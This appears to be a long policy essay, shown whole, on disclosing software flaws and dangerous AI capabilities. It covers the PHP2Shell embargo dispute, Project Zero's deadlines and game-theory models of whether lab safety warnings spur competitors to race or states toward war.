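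The companies that knew about the flaw also disagreed about when to act on it. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo by shipping patches to its own customers before the agreed time. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong. Even if the reports were sound, shipping early protected only Chainguard's customers while giving attackers a patch to study. Someone with evidence of attacks does more good by asking the maintainers to release the patch to everyone.

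Installation was difficult too. InfoQ described operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package, and how to tell whether they had received it. Many servers ran PHP versions too old for the four official releases to fix. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access.

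For defenders, the PHP2Shell leak was a poor substitute for a proper warning. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) says the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that would have told people what to do. One settings change kept circulating as the fix, while nobody mentioned the measure that would have helped until the patch came out.

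By 30 October Whittaker thought that a wave of mass break-ins had largely been averted. A few days later the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as ravaging servers, which other accounts don't support. By December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the evidence, because attackers may have found the flaws hard to use, the filters and closed websites may have stopped them, or some break-ins may still be undiscovered. Taking a site down for a few hours did less harm than losing control of it, at least for organisations that could go offline, which a hospital's booking system might not be able to do.

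### Shorter deadlines

On 13 November Project Zero replaced its policy of allowing makers up to 90 days to patch a flaw and users 30 more to install the patch. It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the present rule, customers have 43 days to update before publication if the maker patches on day 47, and none if it patches on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero publishes after seven days. It can allow more time when publication would cause very widespread harm, and has done so five times in 12 years, according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

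Silvanovich gives several reasons. Someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the secret period. The extra 30 days had stopped helping, because attackers could learn the details from the patch while users believed the flaw was still secret. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can't negotiate over each one. A fixed date removes the need to negotiate and lets both sides automate their part.

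The older rediscovery data suggest that shorter deadlines have a limited benefit. In Herr and colleagues' Chrome records, most duplicate reports came within a month, so cutting the secret period from 90 days to 30 would have avoided only about a third of those made in the first three months. The records understate later rediscovery, but they still suggest that a maker who wants to stay ahead of other finders has to act within weeks, as in the last stage of Project Zero's schedule.

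The companies that Project Zero consulted thought that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while they were still improving their procedures. They also feared that staff would fix the flaws Project Zero had found before more serious ones that had no deadline, or that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. In response, Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline gradually.

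Volunteer maintainers have a stronger objection to deadlines, because a deadline doesn't give them more people to do the repairs. Suppose a project can repair two serious flaws a month and receives reports of ten. Eight of each month's ten will still be unrepaired at the deadline, whether it is 30 days or 90, and the shorter deadline only makes them public 60 days sooner. The same deadline may get all ten fixed at a company that can move more engineers to the work.

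The PHP case gives some support to both sides. The team had no firm deadline in 2024, and a deadline might have forced it to choose one of its imperfect repairs. But once the danger was clear, the work took about two months even with help from several companies. A 60-day deadline would have been tight, and a 30-day deadline would have made the flaws public in September, before there was a patch. The PHP Foundation responded by asking the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. A finder could also begin the deadline period only after sending volunteers a draft repair.

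### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI drew a different lesson from PHP and proposed a process for critical flaws in software that many other products use. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a repair. They also use the strongest AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor may adapt the repair for older versions, a hosting provider may test a temporary protection, and a security company may write filters that block attacks.
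3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included the White House, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the repair and the date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping operators install the patch.

Maintainers decide which organisations to warn early based on how many others each one protects, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only the details its job requires. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it, or the repair stalls.

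The second stage is the most useful because it puts protection in place before attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance a day of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is about 63% when 100 organisations know for ten days and about 18% when they know for two. Maintainers should therefore first tell the few organisations that need weeks to prepare, and tell everyone else in the last day or two.

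OpenAI left some of the hardest questions open, including how long the secret period should last, how to weigh early notice against leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether operators who have lost administrative access to a machine they are entitled to manage should use the flaw to get in and patch it. Using the flaw on other people's machines would be a break-in, so any such programme would need clear legal limits.

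The plan also took a large coalition two months to carry out for PHP. OpenAI expects many more such discoveries in the coming months, and no coalition could do this for thousands of flaws. The plan suits the few flaws that could affect most of the internet. Project Zero's automatic disclosure dates suit the rest, if the software's maker has people to do the work.

### Dangers that no patch fixes

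When the danger is a capability rather than a software flaw, somebody has to work out what could serve as a patch and how long it would take to reach the people at risk. Sometimes the fix is quick. If a laboratory finds that its own model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it can train the model to refuse, or add a filter, before disclosing the finding. Because the model runs on the laboratory's computers, the fix reaches every user at once without anyone having to install it. The filter may still fail against a determined user, and it does nothing about other companies' models or a model whose files people have already downloaded.

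After that, the defences have to be outside the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, but a buyer who is refused can go to a seller that doesn't check, so this defence depends on how many sellers do. Hospitals can watch for unusual infections. A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch for a new disease. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December, about 11 months later. A year later, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the development time to 100 days.

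A capability lead of about seven months is shorter than those 11 months, and vaccine developers can't start until they know which germ to prepare for. Naming the germ best suited to an attack would also help an attacker choose it. People can prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and wider testing, without knowing which germ to expect. A discoverer who wants to warn the public early should therefore emphasise those defences, and privately give the DNA companies the specific information they need to screen orders.

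Harmful persuasion is different because a public warning can be part of the defence. A company that learns criminals can imitate its chief executive's voice can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money. It can adopt that rule in a day, and the warning gives criminals almost no help. Protecting a whole population from manipulation by a chatbot takes much longer, since the people most at risk may never hear the warning, and some of those who do will start to distrust genuine messages too.

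| Danger | Nearest thing to a patch | Likely time | What to say publicly before it is in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in software that updates itself | Software patch | Days after release | That a repair is coming, and when |
| Flaw in old or unsupported software | Replacing or disconnecting the machine | Months or years | Which products are exposed and how to limit the risk |
| Weapons advice from a model the laboratory runs | Training and filters | Days to weeks | Little, until the filter works |
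| The same advice from a downloadable model | Screening of DNA orders, broad health defences | Months to years | That the danger exists and how to prepare, without naming methods |
| Voice fraud | Call-back rules | Days for one company | How the fraud works and how to check a caller |
| Manipulation by chatbots | Limits by developers, public awareness | Years | Signs to look for, but not which techniques work best |

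A public warning should include a detail if readers can use it to protect themselves before an attacker can use it against them. This usually justifies naming a product that people can switch off, but not describing its faulty code. Hardly any technical detail about weapons meets this standard, because the public can't act on it.

People may ignore a vague warning. Administrators shut down websites for PHP2Shell because they had a product name, a severity rating and a date for the patch. A statement that some model has become dangerous includes none of these. A laboratory can make a vague warning more convincing by letting government scientists or independent testers examine the evidence privately and say publicly whether they agree, without revealing the details.

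## Whether a warning speeds up competitors

Once independent testers confirm a lab's warning, the lab's competitors have reason to believe it. If they respond by speeding up their own research, more organisations will soon have the capability, and some may cut corners to get it.

Any loss from pursuit is a result of disclosure, so it adds to E in the break-even rule. In the starting case, where the loss from the fix window is 2, a further loss of 2 from pursuit raises the threshold from 6.1% to 7.5% a year. That could decide the choice for some software flaws. For a laboratory whose lead lasts seven months on average, the loss from pursuit would have to be about 17 before holding became the better choice, because competitors would soon have caught up anyway.

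### What a competitor infers

Ding's model has two laboratories, A and B. A has just finished a safety test and knows three things that B doesn't: whether the test found a hazard, whether A's research is advanced, and how much it would cost A to check the evidence and remove dangerous details before publishing. If the test found a hazard, A can publish proof of it, and defenders then take precautions. The proof contains no measure of A's progress. B sees either a warning or silence, then keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

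A confirmed hazard makes rushing more dangerous for B. But hazards turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning also makes B think A is probably advanced. Catching up is worth more to B when A has a valuable lead that B can still contest. In Ding's numerical example, accelerating is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Accelerating also lowers B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 once B knows the hazard is real. After a warning, B accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced.

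In the example, 70% of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced. If all of them had to publish, B would accelerate after every warning. But A can choose silence. Reporting is worth b to A, which includes its own greater safety and any outside reward. If B accelerates, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't. Let x be the chance that B accelerates after a warning. An advanced laboratory reports when its reporting cost is below b − 3x, and a less advanced one when its cost is below b − x. The costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 12, so B's estimate of the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is

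0.7(b − 3x) / [0.7(b − 3x) + 0.3(b − x)]

Suppose b is 4. If B never accelerated, the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would be 70%, and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that the chance would fall to 44%, and accelerating would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium the chance is 60%, which leaves B indifferent between accelerating and not. Setting the expression to 0.6 gives x = b/6.6, so B accelerates after 61% of warnings.

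At that rate, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a hazard warn the public, compared with 28% of the others. Given the same evidence, a laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 would issue a warning if it were less advanced but not if it were advanced.

Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large to close, learning of it would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to give a warning.

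The result also depends on how much B fears the hazard. If the confirmed hazard added 4 to B's costs instead of 3, and nothing else changed, B would never accelerate. If it added only 1, B would accelerate after every warning. A competitor has most to fear from an accident that would hit its own business, such as losing control of a system. It has less to fear from a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, unless it expects to be blamed or sued. By this reasoning, warnings about hacking are among the most likely to make competitors pursue the capability.

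### Paying laboratories to report

Governments might reward laboratories that report hazards, but in Ding's model a reward raises both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads B to accelerate. Suppose b rises from 4 to 5. If B still accelerated after 61% of warnings, more advanced laboratories would report, and the chance that a warning came from one would rise to about 63%. B would then want to accelerate every time. In equilibrium B accelerates after 76% of warnings, which deters enough advanced laboratories from reporting to keep the chance that a warning comes from one at 60%.

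An official who studied only the published warnings would miss the change. They would see more warnings, all accurate, from the same mix of laboratories as before. If competitors differ in how easily they can accelerate, the mix shifts towards advanced laboratories, but less than it would if competitors did not react.

In the example, the chance of an accident is 3.6% before anyone warns. A public warning cuts it by 3 percentage points when there is a hazard, and pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore help on average if B accelerates after fewer than three quarters of them.

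| A's return from reporting (b) | Share of hazards reported | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (lowest risk) | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.95 | 26% | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel too | 32% | 8% (public warnings only) | −0.159 |

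All the changes are small compared with 3.6%, and Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, so the table can't be used to set a real subsidy. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. A modest reward lowers risk because A ignores the harm an accident would do to B and everyone else. A larger one does more harm than good because pursuit grows faster than the number of warnings.

### A private way to report

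The last row adds a channel that lets A warn defenders without B knowing. Fewer defenders hear about the hazard, so a private report gives only two thirds as much protection, and A's return falls from 4 to 3.75. An advanced laboratory that reports privately gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3x from pursuit. The two amounts are equal when x is 0.25 divided by 3, or about 8%.

With the private channel, B accelerates after 8% of public warnings in equilibrium, down from 61% without it. If B accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and the remaining public warnings would come from laboratories that weren't worth pursuing. If it accelerated less often, all the advanced laboratories would report publicly, and B would want to pursue them. The fall in accident risk is more than six times as large as without the channel.

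Only about a fifth of that benefit comes from the confidential reports. The rest comes from public warnings, which are now more common and much less likely to lead competitors to pursue the capability. With only the confidential channel, accident risk would fall by about 0.125 points. On these numbers, that is much better than public warnings alone but not as good as having both.

By the same arithmetic, if a law made every laboratory publish every hazard, B would always accelerate and accident risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead sent every hazard to defenders confidentially, risk would fall by 0.4 points. This supports Charnock and colleagues' proposed compromise, in which the public gets only general summaries. But Ding warns that compulsory reporting may also change which tests laboratories run.

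All of this depends on B not learning that A has reported anything, which is a stricter condition than keeping the technical details private. Project Glasswing did not meet this condition, because Anthropic announced the programme publicly. A report to a government office with few staff would come closer, though a company that doubts the government's motives may not send one.

### Why unrewarded warnings lower risk

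Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always lower accident risk in Ding's model, even though some of them cause pursuit. Suppose A's only reason to report is that an accident would cost it L. A warning lowers the chance of an accident by σ through better defences. With probability x it also causes pursuit, which raises that chance by d and costs A a further J in lost business. If reporting costs k, A reports only when

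L(σ − dx) ≥ k + Jx

The right-hand side is positive, so A warns only if σ is larger than dx, meaning that the defences reduce risk by more than pursuit adds to it. An outside reward s reduces the right-hand side to k + Jx − s, which can be negative. The reward can therefore lead A to issue a warning that makes an accident more likely.

This guarantee holds only if both laboratories are exposed to the same accident, A correctly judges the benefits of defence and the dangers of pursuit, and A bears the same share of each. If a warning protects A's customers while pursuit endangers strangers, A may issue a harmful warning even without a reward. Few real warnings are entirely unrewarded, because publicity and legal protection also count as rewards. Anthropic's Mythos announcement brought it attention and paying customers for its restricted model, and hacking mostly hurts people outside the AI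 industry. We therefore can't use the guarantee to determine whether the announcement lowered risk.

Unrewarded warnings are also rare. In the example, A reports only 4% of the hazards it finds. In a second equilibrium, nobody reports anything, because each laboratory expects its competitor to treat any warning as proof of a big lead. Ding thinks this silence would be unstable, because laboratories without a big lead lose least from being chased and so have most to gain from reporting. A competitor that realised this would not chase the first laboratory to report.

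### When rivals know where they stand

A competitor has to guess how advanced its rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares three versions of a race between two states to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed research capability. In the unknown case, neither state knows even its own capability. In the private case, each knows only its own, and in the public case, each knows both.

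Each state chooses a level of safety, from 0 to 1, which is the chance that it avoids a disaster if it wins and uses the technology. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is zero the race is a coin toss, and when m is very large the better performer always wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. Seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures how hostile they are.

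In the public case with a very large m and an η of 0.9, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.1, a leader that wins has an 89% chance of causing a disaster, because slowing down would risk losing the race. If the gap is 0.5, the chance is 44%, and if the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. When the race is close, the state behind takes even less care.

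When each state knows only its own capability, it can't see how far ahead or behind it is. Capable states are careful because they expect to be ahead, and weak ones take risks because they fear being behind. Making capabilities public leads rivals who are far apart to take fewer risks and rivals who are close to take more. The net effect depends on m, which sets how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. In the main illustration, public information is safer than private information until m reaches 6 and more dangerous after that. With m at 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. It is never more dangerous for states to know no one's capability, including their own, than for each to know only its own, but a laboratory that has just tested its own model can't go back to not knowing.

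Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with four historical cases:

- After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was close behind. It revived its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite within four months.
- Soviet leaders also boasted about their long-range missiles but did not prove that they had them. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
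- South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match them.
- Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, and they have accepted a treaty instead of racing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The missile case is still a useful warning about vague announcements, because American officials who couldn't check the Soviet boast assumed the worst. Competitors might react the same way to a laboratory that hints at a frightening model without showing evidence.

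So far, a small lead has not decided the AI race. Several developers had models similar to Anthropic's Mythos within five months. By the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this favours openness about capabilities. That could change if a small lead let one company automate its research and pull away.

A safety warning is also less informative than the public case in their model, because readers learn about only one competitor. A company just behind may learn from the leader's warning how close it is, but the leader still doesn't know which companies are close behind. Joint assessments such as METR's are closer to the public case.

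Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, as any developer of dangerous AI can. Each state's own caution then protects it less, which gives it a reason to take less care. But less capable states also have a reason to take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose. The first effect is stronger, so overall risk rises. In a plain summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

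### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader that wants to warn people without starting a race could offer to share some of its discoveries with competitors that agree not to pursue the most dangerous technology. In the draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when this kind of bargain can last. The competitors get useful research that the leader has already tested, and neither side wastes money making the same discovery twice.

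Whether a leader and a laggard can agree not to race also depends on the size of the gap between them. When early advances are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When both the early advances and the final prize are valuable, a bargain works only if the gap is moderate. A laggard that is too close has too good a chance of winning to accept restraint, while one that is too far behind can't threaten the leader enough to make it share.

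Paying a laggard to stop racing doesn't work as well as sharing technology with it. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, so both sides have a continuing reason to keep their word. Stafford and Trager found that technology-sharing deals can last even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

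Their main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power and promise not to build bombs. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Security guarantees from allies also explain some of that restraint. Critics think civilian nuclear help has sometimes spread weapons technology.

The same criticism applies more strongly to AI, because one general model can both write ordinary software and find ways to attack it. A lab could more safely share patches, safety methods and tools for detecting attacks, but these may not be valuable enough to persuade a close competitor to stop. The gap can also move out of the middle range within months, while the treaty has had decades to work.

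### Seeing whether a competitor slows down

A promise of restraint is worth more if competitors can check it. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied this in two 2026 papers. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

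If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can slow to the pace of safety research, and both always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At risk levels in between, either outcome can occur, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A warning could therefore slow both companies if it persuaded them that the risk was higher than they had thought. Ding's model includes the same effect as an extra loss to B when a hazard is confirmed.

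Competitors usually see a new model only when a company releases it. Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis to the case where each company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before release. If that time is six months and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races while its competitor keeps pace with safety research gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the competitor notices. When the risk is in the middle range, the companies can keep pacing themselves only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR.

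Companies may keep racing even when they can observe each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop permanently but learn of each other's decision only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a company that stopped would lose ground for too long before its competitor noticed and followed.

They then added doubt about whether the competitor would ever stop. In one example, a race ends in disaster after one year on average, and each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its competitor is willing to stop. If companies take longer than about 2.3 years on average to learn that a competitor has stopped, they can still agree to stop on the same day. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other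 has stopped. If it is shorter than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, since a willing competitor would soon follow.

The exact figures depend on numbers chosen for the example, but the gap in the middle is a problem for partial measures. Companies that report on their internal models once a year might be tempted to wait for each other's reports. Under the 90-day schedule that Charnock and colleagues proposed, they would gain much less time by waiting.

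### OpenAI after Mythos

Labs have issued few dramatic safety warnings, so there is little evidence on whether real competitors respond as Ding predicts. OpenAI's behaviour after Anthropic's announcement is the obvious case to examine.

- In February 2026, two months before the announcement, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security workers models with fewer restrictions.
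- On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.
- By 9 April OpenAI had almost finished a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to The Week's *OpenAI plans rival to Anthropic's 'dangerous' new AI model 'Mythos'* (2026).
- On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users and announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams.
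- About nine days later it released GPT-5.5, and on 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, as OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecurity model to rival Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) states that OpenAI launched its initiative "in response to Anthropic's". But the programme was already running in February, and the model was probably not a response to news from 7 April, since it was nearly ready on 9 April. OpenAI could still have hurried the last steps, because GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of an existing model with extra training, which takes much less time than building a new one.

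GPT-5.5 is better evidence that OpenAI was already close. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (7 May 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Labs need months to train a leading model, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement.

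In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, OpenAI described its April release as preparation for its own stronger models over the next few months. It had an obvious reason to present its decisions as its own plan. A competitor's warning could still have changed the release date or led OpenAI to devote more computing power to hacking skills in later models, and outsiders would not have seen either change.

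Ding also thinks public records can't show whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's schedule. The announcement included test results, so OpenAI didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the hazard alone, as B does in the model. Much of what OpenAI did in April was give more defenders access, which isn't pursuit in Ding's sense. To identify pursuit, researchers would need to compare OpenAI's actions with its plans for computing power and releases from before 7 April. An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal records could make that comparison without publishing the records.

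### The charge of marketing

Ding quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing." Altman might have meant that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, that it profited from the warning, or both.

The evidence doesn't support a charge that Anthropic's warning was wholly invented. Outside firms confirmed thousands of the flaws that its models found, and no earlier model had completed the UK institute's simulated attack. OpenAI also restricted its own most permissive hacking models to vetted users. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in 2015, and signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. His own warnings don't make his criticism of Anthropic wrong, since a person can believe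 in a danger and still object to a competitor profiting from it.

The more serious part of the charge is that laboratories profit from their warnings, which can happen even when the warnings are accurate. In Ding's model, publicity has the same effect as a subsidy. It encourages more warnings, makes each one more likely to lead competitors to pursue the capability, and removes the guarantee that voluntary warnings lower risk. Independent testing can catch exaggeration, but it doesn't remove the reward for warning. A laboratory could reduce that reward by leaving sales material out of its warning or letting a public body make the announcement.

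Competitors who dismiss a warning as marketing won't speed up because of it. Defenders who dismiss it won't protect themselves either.

### A rumour about a mathematics problem

A clearer case of one laboratory responding to another's progress comes from mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. One was whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the seven, and then set a new internal model to work on all the open ones.

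The agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the start, the agents had proved that a smooth flow can break down. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents, and the effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had heard rumours about Anthropic's models and was "curious if ours could do it too".

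The rumour about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was wrong, or at least badly garbled. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes when it contacted them after finishing its own proof.

This is an unusually direct admission that news of a competitor's progress led a laboratory to act, but it does not prove that the rumour was decisive. OpenAI attributed the effort partly to a sudden improvement in its new model, which it had been training since 28 August. A company with a much stronger model might well have tried it on famous problems within weeks even without the rumour. According to Scientific American, however, Buckmaster said that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after hearing about his work. OpenAI denies having seen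 any of that work before it was public. If Buckmaster is right, the rumour redirected an existing effort rather than starting a new one.

The rumour was also not a safety warning, so it gave OpenAI no new reason to fear going faster. OpenAI spent a few days and some computing power using a model it was already training, which is a much smaller step than bringing forward the next model. The episode is therefore weak evidence that laboratories would rush dangerous research after a warning, though it is good evidence that they watch each other closely.

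The episode also shows a gap in Ding's comparison between warning and silence. In his model, a competitor that hears nothing always keeps to its planned schedule. Here the two mathematicians had not yet published, but a false version of their result reached OpenAI, which acted on it the same day. A laboratory that stays silent to avoid pursuit therefore has to consider that rumours may reach its competitors anyway. An exaggerated rumour could cause more pursuit than an accurate warning, and it would not lead any defender to patch anything.

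## How secrecy and warnings affect the risk of war

If rumours lead a government to suspect that a rival is hiding a dangerous capability, it can speed up its own research, as a company would, but it can also sabotage the rival's projects or go to war. Telling other states about a discovery prevents war in some situations but could start one in others.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

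War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the fighting would have decided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes can't. He imagined two players dividing $100, either of whom can start a fight. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so it is worth $30 to each. Both prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. If A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

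p − c_A and p + c_B

This is the *bargaining range*. It exists whenever war is costly and neither side enjoys gambling.

States can fail to reach a peaceful deal for two main reasons. The first is that each state has private information about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide a strength so that its opponent can't prepare for it. The second is a commitment problem, which may arise because one state will later be strong enough to break the deal.

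In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be stronger than Russia thought, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it intended to win.

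### Hidden strength

An example with invented numbers shows the same problem. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A wins a war with probability 0.7 if it has a secret capability, such as access to B's military networks, and 0.5 if it doesn't. B doesn't know whether A has the capability, and it makes one offer that A must accept or answer with war. A accepts 0.6 or more if it has the capability and 0.4 or more if it doesn't.

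| B's offer | If A lacks the capability | If A has it | B's average result if it thinks the capability 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 | A fights, B expects 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | A accepts, B keeps 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |

B offers 0.4 and takes a 30% risk of war. It does the same whenever it thinks the capability less than 50% likely.

If A proved it had the capability, B would offer 0.6 and this war would not happen. But the proof may also show B how to defend itself. Suppose it lets B cut A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6. B then needs to offer only 0.5, whereas if A keeps the capability secret, it gets 0.6, either because a cautious B offers that much or by fighting. So A conceals the capability, and the risk of war remains.

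B takes the whole gain from avoiding war here because it makes the only offer. If the two sides split that gain equally, A would reveal the capability as long as proving it lowered A's chance of winning by less than 0.1. A state can therefore benefit from revealing a strength that its rival would struggle to counter.

An unproved claim achieves very little, because a state without the capability would make the same claim. If B believed it, that state's settlement would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Fearon showed in a similar game that an announcement that takes no sacrifice to make leaves the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

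A signal of strength is convincing only if a weaker state would be unable or unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops meets that condition but can cause the war it is meant to prevent. A state with a strong AI model can show its strength more safely by finding serious flaws in widely used software and getting them fixed. A state without such a model couldn't do this on the same scale, and the stronger state gives up only the chance to exploit the flaws it reports.

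It is uncertain how well real leaders interpret such evidence. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent refused to back down.

### Rising strength

Proof has a different effect when a state is not yet strong but soon will be. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another next year. A would win a war this year with probability p1 and next year with probability p2, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes. If there is no war this year, A will offer B next year only what B could get by fighting, which is 1 − p2 − c, where c is B's cost of war. Even if A gives up the whole of this year's prize, peace is worth

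1 + (1 − p2 − c)

to B, while attacking now is worth

2(1 − p1) − c

The cost of war cancels out of the comparison, so B attacks when A's later chance of winning (p2) is more than twice its current chance (p1). For example, if A's chance will rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and war costs B 0.1, attacking is worth 1.3 to B and peace is worth at most 1.1.

A can promise to be generous next year, but B can't hold it to the promise. In Fearon's account, a declining state like B fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Before the First World War, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army and what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

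His own model has no final year, and this makes B more willing to attack, because one year's concessions can't make up for a permanent loss. If each year counts for 10% less than the one before, and war costs B as much as one year's whole prize, B attacks when it expects A's chance of winning to rise from 40% to more than about 46%.

The result changes if war is costly enough. In the two-year example, if war cost B more than 0.4, B would rather take the whole prize this year and nothing next year than attack. War between nuclear powers would surely cost more than that, so an open attack is much less likely than the examples with smaller costs suggest, though sabotage or a blockade would cost less than open war.

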